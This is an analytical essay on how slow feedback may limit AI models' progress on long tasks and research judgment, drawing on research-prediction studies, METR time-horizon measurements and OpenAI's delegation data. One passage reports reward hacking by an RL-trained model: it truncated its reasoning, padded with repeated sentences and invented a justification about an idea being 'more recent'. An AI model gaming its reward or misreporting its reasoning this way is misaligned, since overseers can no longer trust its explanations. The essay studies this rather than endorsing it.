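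The largest training runs resemble robotics in several other ways. They need scarce equipment, so running many copies at once is expensive. Hardware also breaks. When Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. And a new model usually contains many changes, so it's hard to tell which ones helped or hurt. If the result is disappointing, the company can't afford to repeat the run without each change in turn.

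Unlike a robot, a training run can return to an earlier state almost exactly. Engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and everything else the program needs to continue. If a chip fails, they replace it and resume from the last checkpoint, losing only the work since then.

Checkpoints also let engineers try alternatives from the middle of a run. If the loss suddenly rises on day 60, they can return to an earlier checkpoint and test four remedies for a day each. This takes four days of computing, compared with 244 if each test started from the beginning. SPROUT similarly restarted software tasks from saved points. Researchers can also compare datasets this way. *Signal and Noise* describes work that estimates each dataset's value by adding it in the middle of training, rather than training a new model on it from scratch.

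Software can record the loss and other measurements throughout a run with little overhead. A scaling law predicts the loss, so engineers can notice a serious problem before a 90-day run ends. Stopping a bad run on day five saves about 94% of its computing time. A robot arm's attempt lasts only about half a minute, so stopping it early saves almost no time, and a person may still have to pick up a dropped object.

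Early measurements can mislead, as small models can. A high learning rate can make a run look worse until engineers lower the rate near the end. Checkpoints also help little with decisions that shape the whole run, such as the number of layers or how the program divides text into tokens, because engineers usually have to start again to change them. The loss is also a limited guide to how well the finished model will write software or carry out research, especially because the model still has to go through RL.

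The gap in computing between ordinary experiments and the largest runs may keep growing. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that computing for notable models rose 4.1-fold a year. If that continued, an experiment with a thousandth of the computing of this year's largest run would have about 1/4,100 of the computing of next year's. To keep the ratio the same, a company would have to increase the computing for each experiment at the same rate.

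Each large run can still improve thousands of small ones. Before a large run, a company can record what its small experiments predict for the loss and for particular abilities, then compare these predictions with the result. If the predictions are consistently off, it can correct the scaling law and reconsider ideas it had rejected. The company can't tell from one run which of 30 changes caused the error, but it can use the saved checkpoints and measurements to choose which changes to test again at a smaller size.

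## Judging which research is worth doing

A company that made 30 changes to its latest model but can retest only five has to guess which five matter. Such decisions call for research judgment, or research taste, which is skill at choosing questions, experiments and interpretations before anyone knows the results.

Judging which research is worth doing has the slowest feedback of all the long tasks that developers want models to do. Suppose a researcher spends six months on each project and picks it from five possibilities. In ten years she makes 20 choices and sees 20 outcomes, which carry at most 20 bits of information if each project either succeeds or fails. A robot arm making 104 grasps an hour gets 20 outcomes in less than 12 minutes. The researcher also never learns what the 80 projects she turned down would have produced, so she can't tell whether a modest success was the best of her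 five options or the worst.

Research outcomes are also noisy. A good idea can fail because of a bug or a badly chosen dataset, and a weak one can succeed by luck. The online essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* describes the evidence about which ideas are good as sparse and very late.

### Scores before and after the work

Reviewers can score a proposal as soon as it is written, so accurate scores would remove the delay. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested the accuracy of such scores by having researchers carry out proposals that experts had already scored. Experts wrote some of the proposals, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote some. All proposed new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as coding, safety and social bias.

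Forty-three researchers each chose their preferred topics and then received an idea at random. Nineteen received an idea from a person and 24 received one from the model. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent an average of 103 hours each. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. Neither the researchers nor the reviewers knew where an idea came from. The table shows the average review scores out of 10.

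| Measure | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The model's ideas scored well above people's at first, but their scores then fell significantly more on every measure. People's ideas finished ahead, though with only 43 projects that lead could be due to chance.

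Reviewers of proposals often assumed that the method would work. Once a project was finished, reviewers could see whether it had, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. The model was also worse at planning experiments that a researcher could afford. One of its ideas had impressed the first reviewers by calling for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers. The researcher used a model as the grader instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human checking. Six of the model's ideas lost a human evaluation in this way, but excluding them did not change the result.

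The experts showed no sign of being able to tell which proposals would turn out best. This problem isn't visible in the averages, and it is more serious for anyone who wants to use early scores as a reward. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after the work was 0.16 for people's ideas and −0.09 for the model's, and for excitement about the model's ideas it was −0.32. These figures are rough, because the two rounds had different reviewers and the sample was small. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of −0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3.

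Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the study is a poor guide to the ideas of current models. Its evidence about reviewers is less dated because the reviewers were human experts. *rTaste* (2026) examined small experiments that newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, proposed after reading a recent paper. Most were sound, but most either tested the paper's own claims or extended it in a way that many researchers would have thought of, and few opened a new direction.

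Si and colleagues paid researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and reviewers $50 a review. That comes to about $2,900 per idea before computing costs. Scoring a single GRPO group of 64 ideas this way would cost over $180,000 and take three months.

### Predicting results that are already known

Researchers have already published the results of a vast number of experiments. A developer can hide one of these results from a model, have the model predict it, and check the prediction at once. Each episode takes seconds, though the original experiment may have taken months.

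In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict which method had won on most of the paper's benchmarks, and let it search for related papers. The fine-tuned model picked the winner in about 77% of 1,585 test pairs, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning.

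They also compared the system with 25 experts on a harder set of 45 pairs. Five experts judged each pair, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, against 64.4% for the system. The difference is only seven pairs, and the experts spent about nine minutes on each pair. Picking the best expert for each topic in hindsight would have given 60%.

The test would be worthless if the model had already seen the answers, so every test pair included at least one method published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search tool returned only earlier papers. The descriptions left out all results. Attaching the names of famous laboratories to the losing methods did little to mislead the system. Wen and colleagues also had a language model suggest hundreds of possible shortcuts, such as preferring the more specialised method. Averaged over 289 of these, accuracy was 81.3% where following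 the shortcut would have picked the winner and 68.5% where it would not. The system probably uses some superficial clues, but they can't explain most of its success.

Published papers are a biased sample because methods that fail often go unreported. Testing on the then-unpublished projects from the ideation-execution study avoided this bias. The system correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat the standard method in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). That is encouraging, but with so few cases the true rate could be between about 47% and 78%.

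Much smaller models can learn the same kind of task. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on public leaderboards for language tasks. Its accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A prediction counted only if the model chose the same idea when the two appeared in the opposite order, so random guessing would score 25%. But the training and test ideas came from the same years, which makes this a weaker test of foresight than Wen and colleagues' test. In other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the model's accuracy fell to 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5's.

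Mule and colleagues also used RL to train the model to explain its choices, but the explanations were open to reward hacking. One version stopped reasoning partway through training. When the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated the same few sentences before giving its verdict. Another version justified its choice by calling one idea "more recent", although neither description had a date.

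Even an imperfect predictor can save a lot of computing. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas would work, and a model correctly classifies 80% of the good ideas and 80% of the bad ones. It would approve 8 good ideas and 18 bad ones, so a developer who tested only those would find 8 of the 10 good ideas with 26 experiments instead of 100. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an agent that predicts which programs will do well before running any. It reached its final solution six times as fast as agents that relied on running their programs, and its results were 6% better.

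Leading models now have some of this ability without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose 288 changes to programs for Kaggle competitions, ran each change, and compared the results with five models' predictions. Claude Opus 5.5 was right about whether a change would help or hurt 82% of the time. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly in line with the results. Under a simple statistical model, R² indicates how useful a predictor is for choosing among many ideas:

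average gain from the idea it ranks first = √R² × gain from the best idea.

Opus 5.5 would therefore get about 70% of the possible gain, and Kimi K3, with an R² of 0.13, about 36%.

The mistakes could be large. GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in the penalty that keeps a dog-breed classifier's weights small, expecting it to lower the score. Opus 5.5 predicted a big drop, but the score rose substantially. Bansal and colleagues conclude that predictions can help decide what to run first but can't yet replace the experiments. Their runs lasted at most 15 minutes. They ran each idea only once, so some apparent errors may be noise in the results.

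A laboratory can safely skip an experiment only if it knows that the prediction of its result is reliable. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predictions about natural science experiments, models predicted the results correctly 14 to 26% of the time and human experts about 20%. The experts were right about 80% of the time when they considered a result predictable without an experiment, and about 5% of the time when they considered it least predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their confidence.

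### Citations and reviews as rewards

Predicting which of two methods will win on a benchmark doesn't show whether the benchmark measures anything important. Some groups have used citations from later papers to train models to judge the value of research more broadly.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled about 720,000 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period, and used RL to train models to predict which paper had more citations. Their best model's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, and it scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after the training data ended. Researchers' fame explains little of the improvement, because training also helped when both papers were linked to the same professor. However, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training. Its training data may have included some citation counts for older papers, but general ability could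 also account for much of its score.

Tong and colleagues gave their models titles and abstracts, and an abstract usually describes finished work. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) point out in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* that a model could rely on the phrasing of the results or the popularity of the topic. So they extracted each paper's goal and main idea, without the results, and trained a model to place the paper in one of five citation levels. It chose the right level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. This task is closer to judging a proposal, though every idea in the data had already led to a paper.

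Both groups then used their trained judges to provide the reward when training a model to propose ideas. In Tong and colleagues' work, three other language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time. With an untrained model as the judge during training, the figure was 73.0%, so training the judge on citations added only 8.5 points. Nobody carried out the ideas, and given how the proposals in the ideation-execution study fared, approval from other models is weak evidence that the ideas would work.

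Citations also have faults that more data won't fix. They take years to accumulate, and Tong and colleagues note that some influential papers receive few at first. A paper on a crowded topic has more potential readers to cite it than an equally good paper on a neglected one. A company's most valuable result of the year may be an experiment that stops it from wasting a large training run, but that result will never be cited if the company keeps it secret. Training a model to maximise predicted citations would reward it for choosing fashionable topics, and long training against any such grader risks the over-optimisation described earlier. *TastyBench*, which found models poor at predicting how fast papers gather citations, also concludes that citations are probably a flawed measure of taste.

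Reviewers' scores arrive in months instead of years, but they record opinions. According to a figure Wen and colleagues cite, reviewers agreed about 76% of the time on whether a major conference should accept a paper. In their own experiment, mathematical complexity often misled experts into choosing the weaker method.

Another approach is to check whether a model's ideas resemble papers that appeared later. *HindSight* (2026) did this for 200 ideas and found that the ones a model judge rated as more novel were less likely to match a real paper (a correlation of −0.29). The judge may have rated ideas as original when they were only strange. But an excellent idea that nobody pursued also scores zero on this test.

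The same difficulty affects tests that use researchers' own plans. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), models read about a project and chose what to study next. They often showed a consistent preference for a different direction from the one the project's authors had recommended. That can't be counted as a mistake unless someone pursues both directions and compares the results.

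### Does judgment have to come from experience?

People who expect research judgment to lag behind other abilities think it depends on having seen many experiments succeed and fail. *Research is exploration*, a comment on a forecast of AI progress, describes this judgment, or taste, as a set of rules of thumb for generating and choosing experiments. On this account, taste comes from experience rather than a general capacity, though the experience can be indirect, such as reading textbooks or interviewing experts. Thinking for longer also helps, but *Research is exploration* tentatively predicts that the benefit falls off sharply until new results arrive. If so, a model's judgment about a new kind of AI system can't improve much without experiments on that kind of system.

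The opposing view is that good judgment largely follows from general ability. The best evidence for it comes from Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, who measured how well models design experiments and interpret the results. The model being tested proposes each experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carries it out on a single chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions on eight AI research problems, at least two on each, and used the best attempt at each problem as the standard. They then calculated

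compute multiplier = computing the expert needed ÷ computing the model needed for the same score.

Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing as the best expert. For leading models, the multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI companies may not yet be training for this skill directly, in which case the gains would be a by-product of general progress. Progress was much slower when measured by the quality of the final result, regardless of the computing used, with a doubling about every 15 months and no sign of acceleration.

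*TasteVal* tests judgment where feedback is fast. The problem is given, the computing limit is 40 hours, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. When the researchers also hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems this could be chance. In much real research, people likewise have to decide for themselves what counts as progress. The models also did little to check whether improvements were due to chance, which would be harmful in longer projects. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

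None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, and none of the experts' submissions did either. The problems may not have required anything new, so this result is weak evidence that models lack originality.

A second argument against a lag is that many quick experiments can make up for poor guesses. Suppose one researcher's ideas work 10% of the time and another's 30%. On average, the first needs ten experiments per success and the second a little over three. If each experiment costs $5, the first researcher spends only about $33 more per success. If each costs $1 million and takes a month, the first spends almost $7 million more and takes nearly seven months longer if the experiments run one after another. Judgment therefore matters most for expensive experiments with no cheap substitute, such as tests of ideas that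 help only in large models.

Faster implementation could also speed up some slow feedback. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that tools that turn a researcher's instructions into working code offer large gains, even without an autonomous AI researcher. In the ideation-execution study, most of the 103 hours per idea were spent on human work, because testing a prompting method doesn't require a long training run. An agent that did this work in a day could return a result the next morning. It could also carry out all five of a researcher's options instead of one, showing her outcomes she would normally never see.

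Models can also learn from far more outcomes than any person. Wen and colleagues argue that people build intuition slowly through experience, while a model can absorb it from many papers and may notice patterns that people miss. If a company has 1,000 researchers who each finish two projects a year, a model trained on its records can learn from 2,000 outcomes a year, including failures that are never published.

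This advantage depends on how well old results apply to new questions. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the same pairs as GPT-4.1, its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They suspect that weaker reasoning and older knowledge of the field both held it back. The first explanation supports the view that judgment follows from general ability, and the second suggests that a model must be updated with new results to keep judging research well.

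Both sides accept that judgment has to come from outcomes of some kind. The studies of prediction support the view that recorded outcomes are enough, at least for choosing between methods and designing short experiments. They provide much less support for using recorded outcomes to choose which problem to work on, because their rewards were benchmark results, citations and opinions, none of which measures whether a question was worth answering.

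A company could collect better evidence about its researchers' judgment by picking a few rejected proposals at random and carrying them out alongside the ones they chose. If the chosen proposals did no better than the rejected ones, the researchers' judgment would add nothing. With agents doing the work, the comparison might take days for a prompting method, but it would take another large training run for a new model design that shows its value only at full scale.

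## Long tasks in tests and in laboratories' own work

If slow feedback holds AI models back, they should do worse on work whose results come late or are hard to check, and improve at it more slowly. Evidence on this appeared in autumn 2026, when METR extended its tests to longer and more open-ended tasks and OpenAI published success rates for the work that its researchers delegate to agents.

### METR's longer tasks

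METR's earlier test suite has 228 tasks, such as writing a particular function or training a classifier. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains how METR timed them. Typically, about four engineers per task worked from the same instructions as the models, and a program scored their solutions. METR took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

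METR then fits a curve for each model:

log-odds of success = a − b × log2(human time)

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It is 0 when the two are equal, so the 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 0. If b is 0.6 and the horizon is 27 hours, the model completes 80% of tasks that take a person about five and a half hours and 42% of tasks that take a person a 40-hour week.

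Estimating the 50% point requires tasks the model fails as well as tasks it passes, and the earlier suite was running out of tasks that models failed. METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and the newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's confidence interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours.

The update of 20 November 2026 added tasks that would take people much longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 110 days, towards the fast end of earlier estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes METR's previous figures of 131 days for the period since 2023 (uncertainty range 107 to 161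 days) and 196 days for 2019 to 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

These results are evidence against the idea that task length alone stops models from learning, but they don't test slow feedback directly. The 27 hours are the time a human needs, not the length of a model's episode. A program can also check the answers to these tasks, so developers can train models on similar work cheaply.

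### Tasks without a clear score

METR also added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

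Models had still improved at designing evaluations. A year earlier, METR had rated them "clearly below the bar", and it now rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A borderline grade evidently doesn't mean that METR would use the design. The two grades also can't show whether models are improving more slowly at this than at coding, because nobody knows how many doublings of a time horizon separate them.

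Evaluations and philosophical arguments are hard to score for different reasons. Researchers can eventually find out whether an evaluation is good by running it on several models and checking whether they learn anything new. This takes time and staff, so feedback is slow. People may never all agree on whether a philosophical argument is good. The weak results on arguments are therefore better evidence about the effects of lacking agreement than about the effects of slow feedback.

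Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR has only a few tasks of this kind and that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Other comparisons also suggest that recent gains are uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in the pace of progress since 2023 on four measures. Progress had sped up on three of them: METR's time horizons, a mathematics index and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

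The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, although a program scores it too. It gives a model five attempts to submit working machine learning code, without tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their RL at such restricted conditions. If so, fast progress requires both an automatic score and training on something similar. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

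Computer use is a middle case, which Dwarkesh Patel gives as an example of work that is easy to score but hard to practise. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites a 2025 METR analysis, by Kwa and Cheng, which found that time horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, but growing at a similar rate. At a doubling every four months, that gap is about two years. Patel's impression was that progress was much slower. The 2025 figures suggest that difficulty in practising a task can leave models far behind on it without necessarily slowing their improvement.

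### How reliable the trend is

METR's doubling time is more reliable than its horizons. If every human time in the suite were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. Only errors that differ between short and long tasks affect the doubling time.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's results with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. METR's averages also leave out people's failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. Counting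 those attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

METR may have given harder tasks to stronger engineers, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test. If those engineers finished the longest tasks in half the time that the engineers on the short tasks would have needed, an improvement from 1 hour to 32 hours would look like one from 1 hour to 16, or four doublings instead of five. Over 20 months, the doubling time would appear to be five months when it was really four. Estimated times could cause the opposite error, making progress look faster than it is, if experts overestimate how long the longest tasks take people.

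Nguyen and Fithian examined a different assumption, that each doubling of human time is an equal increase in difficulty, as METR's curve treats it. When they let the data determine the relationship, difficulty for AI barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth. Their data end in May 2026, so they can't show whether the new, longer tasks also include ranges where difficulty barely rises.

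A reliable trend on METR's tasks can still be a poor guide to other work. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work. They need little background knowledge and have clear criteria for success. In METR's original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports data from the messier kind of work. An AI agent classified records of OpenAI researchers' sessions with coding agents, looking for evidence of whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose from January to July at every length. But in the last six months of that period, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

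OpenAI published its second *Research acceleration* report (2026) in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the report's success rates for October. For the group of shorter tasks, these rates count only tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in.

| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
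| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's type of curve to these four figures gives rough time horizons. With 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups, the 50% horizon rose from 40 to 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October. It doubled every four or five months, only somewhat more slowly than on METR's tasks, but the October level is about one-twelfth of 27 hours.

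Success rates rose 22 percentage points in the longer group and 23 in the shorter group. The odds of success rose 3.6-fold on the longer tasks and 2.9-fold on the shorter ones. If longer tasks were harder to learn because of their feedback, the longer group should have improved less. The results are therefore modest evidence against a strong effect of length, at least up to eight hours, but they provide little evidence about tasks that take weeks.

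OpenAI's method has weaknesses that could make its figures too high or too low. The September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose that 30 of 100 tasks are uncertain and 32 of the other 70 succeed. The reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The missing tasks are likely to include many whose results are slow or hard to judge, which matter most here. A model also classifies the tasks, so it may count a confident report of success as real success.

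The tasks probably changed too, because researchers began using agents much more. In mid-August, the median researcher's agent use was worth more than $600 a day at OpenAI's public prices. By October, the figure was $2,400. Researchers may have learned which jobs agents do well, which would raise the success rate even if the models didn't improve. They may also have handed over harder jobs as the models improved, which would lower it. OpenAI's grouping by length doesn't remove either effect, because one three-hour task can be much harder than another.

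Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Slow feedback doesn't obviously explain this difference, because engineers can test inference code within minutes by checking that the model still gives the same answers and measuring its speed. Difficulty, unfamiliar code and the length of the tasks are all plausible explanations.

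These data contain little about research judgment, because researchers seldom delegated it. In the September report, OpenAI sorted its agents' text by the type of work it was for, and very little was for high-level planning. Agents were better known for troubleshooting. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Researchers get quick feedback on a repair to research infrastructure, because they can see whether the experiment starts.

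In the November report's interviews, researchers still criticised agents' judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights about pre-training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

In September, OpenAI also announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours only because the intern's tasks are well defined and a person directs the work. Many of the tasks in OpenAI's records probably aren't well defined, and the November figures measure performance without a person directing the work.

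### Nine minutes or nine hours

The writer Ramez Naam thinks benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google. It uses an 80% success rate, which is closer to what a person needs before leaving an agent alone with a job. In Faisal's summary, Naam's internal horizons are about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark estimates were 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six to nine hours.

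He attributes this to how benchmark tasks are selected. Designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, so they leave out much of what makes ordinary work difficult. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's internal figure is plausible. Extending a curve through the two October success rates gives 80% success at about 16 minutes. The size of the gap is less certain, partly because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of using measured ones. In one comparison, this method gave the leading model on 1 September a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. METR's measurements in November reached 27 hours at only 50% success. Horizons at 80% are several times shorter, so his estimate was probably too high. With a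 benchmark horizon of five and a half hours, the ratio would be about 27.

Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, and both internal horizons fall in that range. If the same is true of OpenAI's short tasks, a small improvement in the models could raise the 80% horizon from 9 minutes to 30 and cut Naam's ratio by more than two thirds.

Another objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for a bug fix when the fault is in another company's software, or for a speed-up that the hardware can't deliver. Suppose 15% of tasks are like this, and the model has the 27-hour horizon from the earlier example on the others. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, it has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones, which lowers its 80% horizon from about five and a half hours to just over one. Its 50% horizon falls by only a third,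 from 27 hours to 18. If 20% of tasks were impossible, the model could never reach 80% overall, however short the tasks were.

A changing mix of tasks could also hide progress. If the share of impossible tasks rose from 10% to 15% because researchers had become more ambitious, the measured 80% horizon would fall by more than half with no change in the model, cancelling about four months of growth at METR's rate. In an addendum, Naam answers the point about impossible tasks, along with objections that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure and that Anthropic's models may be far ahead. Public data can't settle whether Anthropic's models are far ahead. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

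METR and OpenAI also count hours differently. METR times people who are new to the task, and compares these people to a new employee or a freelance contractor. OpenAI's estimates are supposed to reflect the time a person would need for a job inside its own research organisation. If those estimates are for someone who already knows the code, a job that OpenAI counts as two hours might take the people METR times six.

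These objections weaken Naam's main point but don't refute it. A 27-hour horizon is not a good reason to leave an agent alone for three days of ordinary research. But his ratios depend too much on the choice of 80% to show how much less capable agents are in real work.

### Several causes of the same gap

Suppose an OpenAI researcher asks an agent why a new mixture of training data has lowered a model's coding scores, a question she would need six hours to answer herself. The agent returns a wrong explanation. Perhaps developers seldom trained it on investigations this long because the feedback was too slow. Or perhaps she didn't specify which scores she meant, a colleague had changed the test the week before and mentioned it only in conversation, or she delegated the problem because she had already failed to solve it. OpenAI would record each case the same way, as a failure on a task of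 four to eight hours.

At 50% success, the gap between METR's longest horizon and OpenAI's internal one is about 12-fold, but fairly mild assumptions leave little of it for slow feedback to explain. If newcomers need three times as long as OpenAI's researchers, the gap shrinks to fourfold. If 15% of delegated tasks are also impossible, it falls below threefold, and vague requests could easily account for the rest. These assumptions are guesses, though, and smaller adjustments would leave plenty of room for feedback to have a large effect.

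Even the decline in agents' success on longer tasks has more than one explanation. In 2025, Ord suggested that an agent runs the same risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human, so its chance of success halves with each fixed increase in task length. Later analyses seemed to show that the risk falls as a task goes on, and he changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that comparing different tasks can't establish that the risk falls within a task either.

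Suppose half of all tasks are awkward and half are routine. The chance of success halves every hour on an awkward task and every 20 hours on a routine one. About 27% of attempts fail during the first hour. Of the attempts still going after five hours, only about 5% fail during the sixth, because nearly all the awkward tasks have already failed. The hourly risk of failure seems to fall sharply, although it stays constant within each task.

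Real tasks of similar length can differ widely in how reliably a model completes them. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Since the tasks were nearly the same length, something else decided most of the outcomes. That could have been how familiar the work was from training, which would again make feedback a cause, or equally a missing skill that no amount of practice at that kind of task would supply.

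OpenAI could remove one source of confusion by giving each new model the same sample of old requests, a fixed set of tasks like the script in METR's fine-tuning pilot. It could also write a second version of each request that adds the missing background and states the goal precisely. If success rose sharply with the second versions, context and instructions would be the main problem; otherwise, poor training on long work would become a better explanation.

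That test would still separate missing context from slow feedback, although the two partly overlap. A good human researcher who received the vague request about coding scores would ask which scores, and whether anyone had changed the test. An agent can learn to do the same, but if it practises only on complete, self-contained tasks, it never gains anything by asking. To learn when a question is worth a colleague's time, it needs episodes in which information is missing, somebody can supply it, and the consequences of not asking appear only hours later.

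## What slow feedback would mean for takeoff speed

If agents learn slowly from long tasks, AI systems will take longer to become able to do AI research without people. Feedback in their research may still be slow after that, because a training run takes the same time whether a person or an AI starts it, and this would limit how fast AI improves.

### A later start and a slower pace

Either effect can occur without the other. Training on long projects could be so slow that AI can't run research alone until 2032, even if most useful experiments turn out to be small and quick. Progress would then be ordinary until 2032 and very fast afterwards. Skills learned on short tasks could instead carry over so well that AI takes over research in 2028, while testing the best ideas still requires large training runs.

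Suppose that in one scenario AI automates research in 2028 and makes it 2.5 times as fast, and in another AI automates research in 2032 and makes it 15 times as fast. Between 2028 and 2032, research in the first scenario makes ten years' worth of progress at the old pace, and research in the second makes four. The second scenario then catches up in about six months. A forecast of when AI will automate research is therefore a poor guide to how fast research will go afterward.

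The two effects can also influence each other. Slow experiments delay the discovery of better training methods, which could delay automation. That delay would give companies more time to build data centres, so automated research might begin with more computing power and shorter queues.

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He separates evidence that AI will soon automate AI research from evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. The same finding can be strong evidence for one and weak evidence for the other.

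### Waiting for experiments

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Faster agents shorten the thinking and programming at every stage, but they still have to wait for experiments to run.

Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster:

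speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

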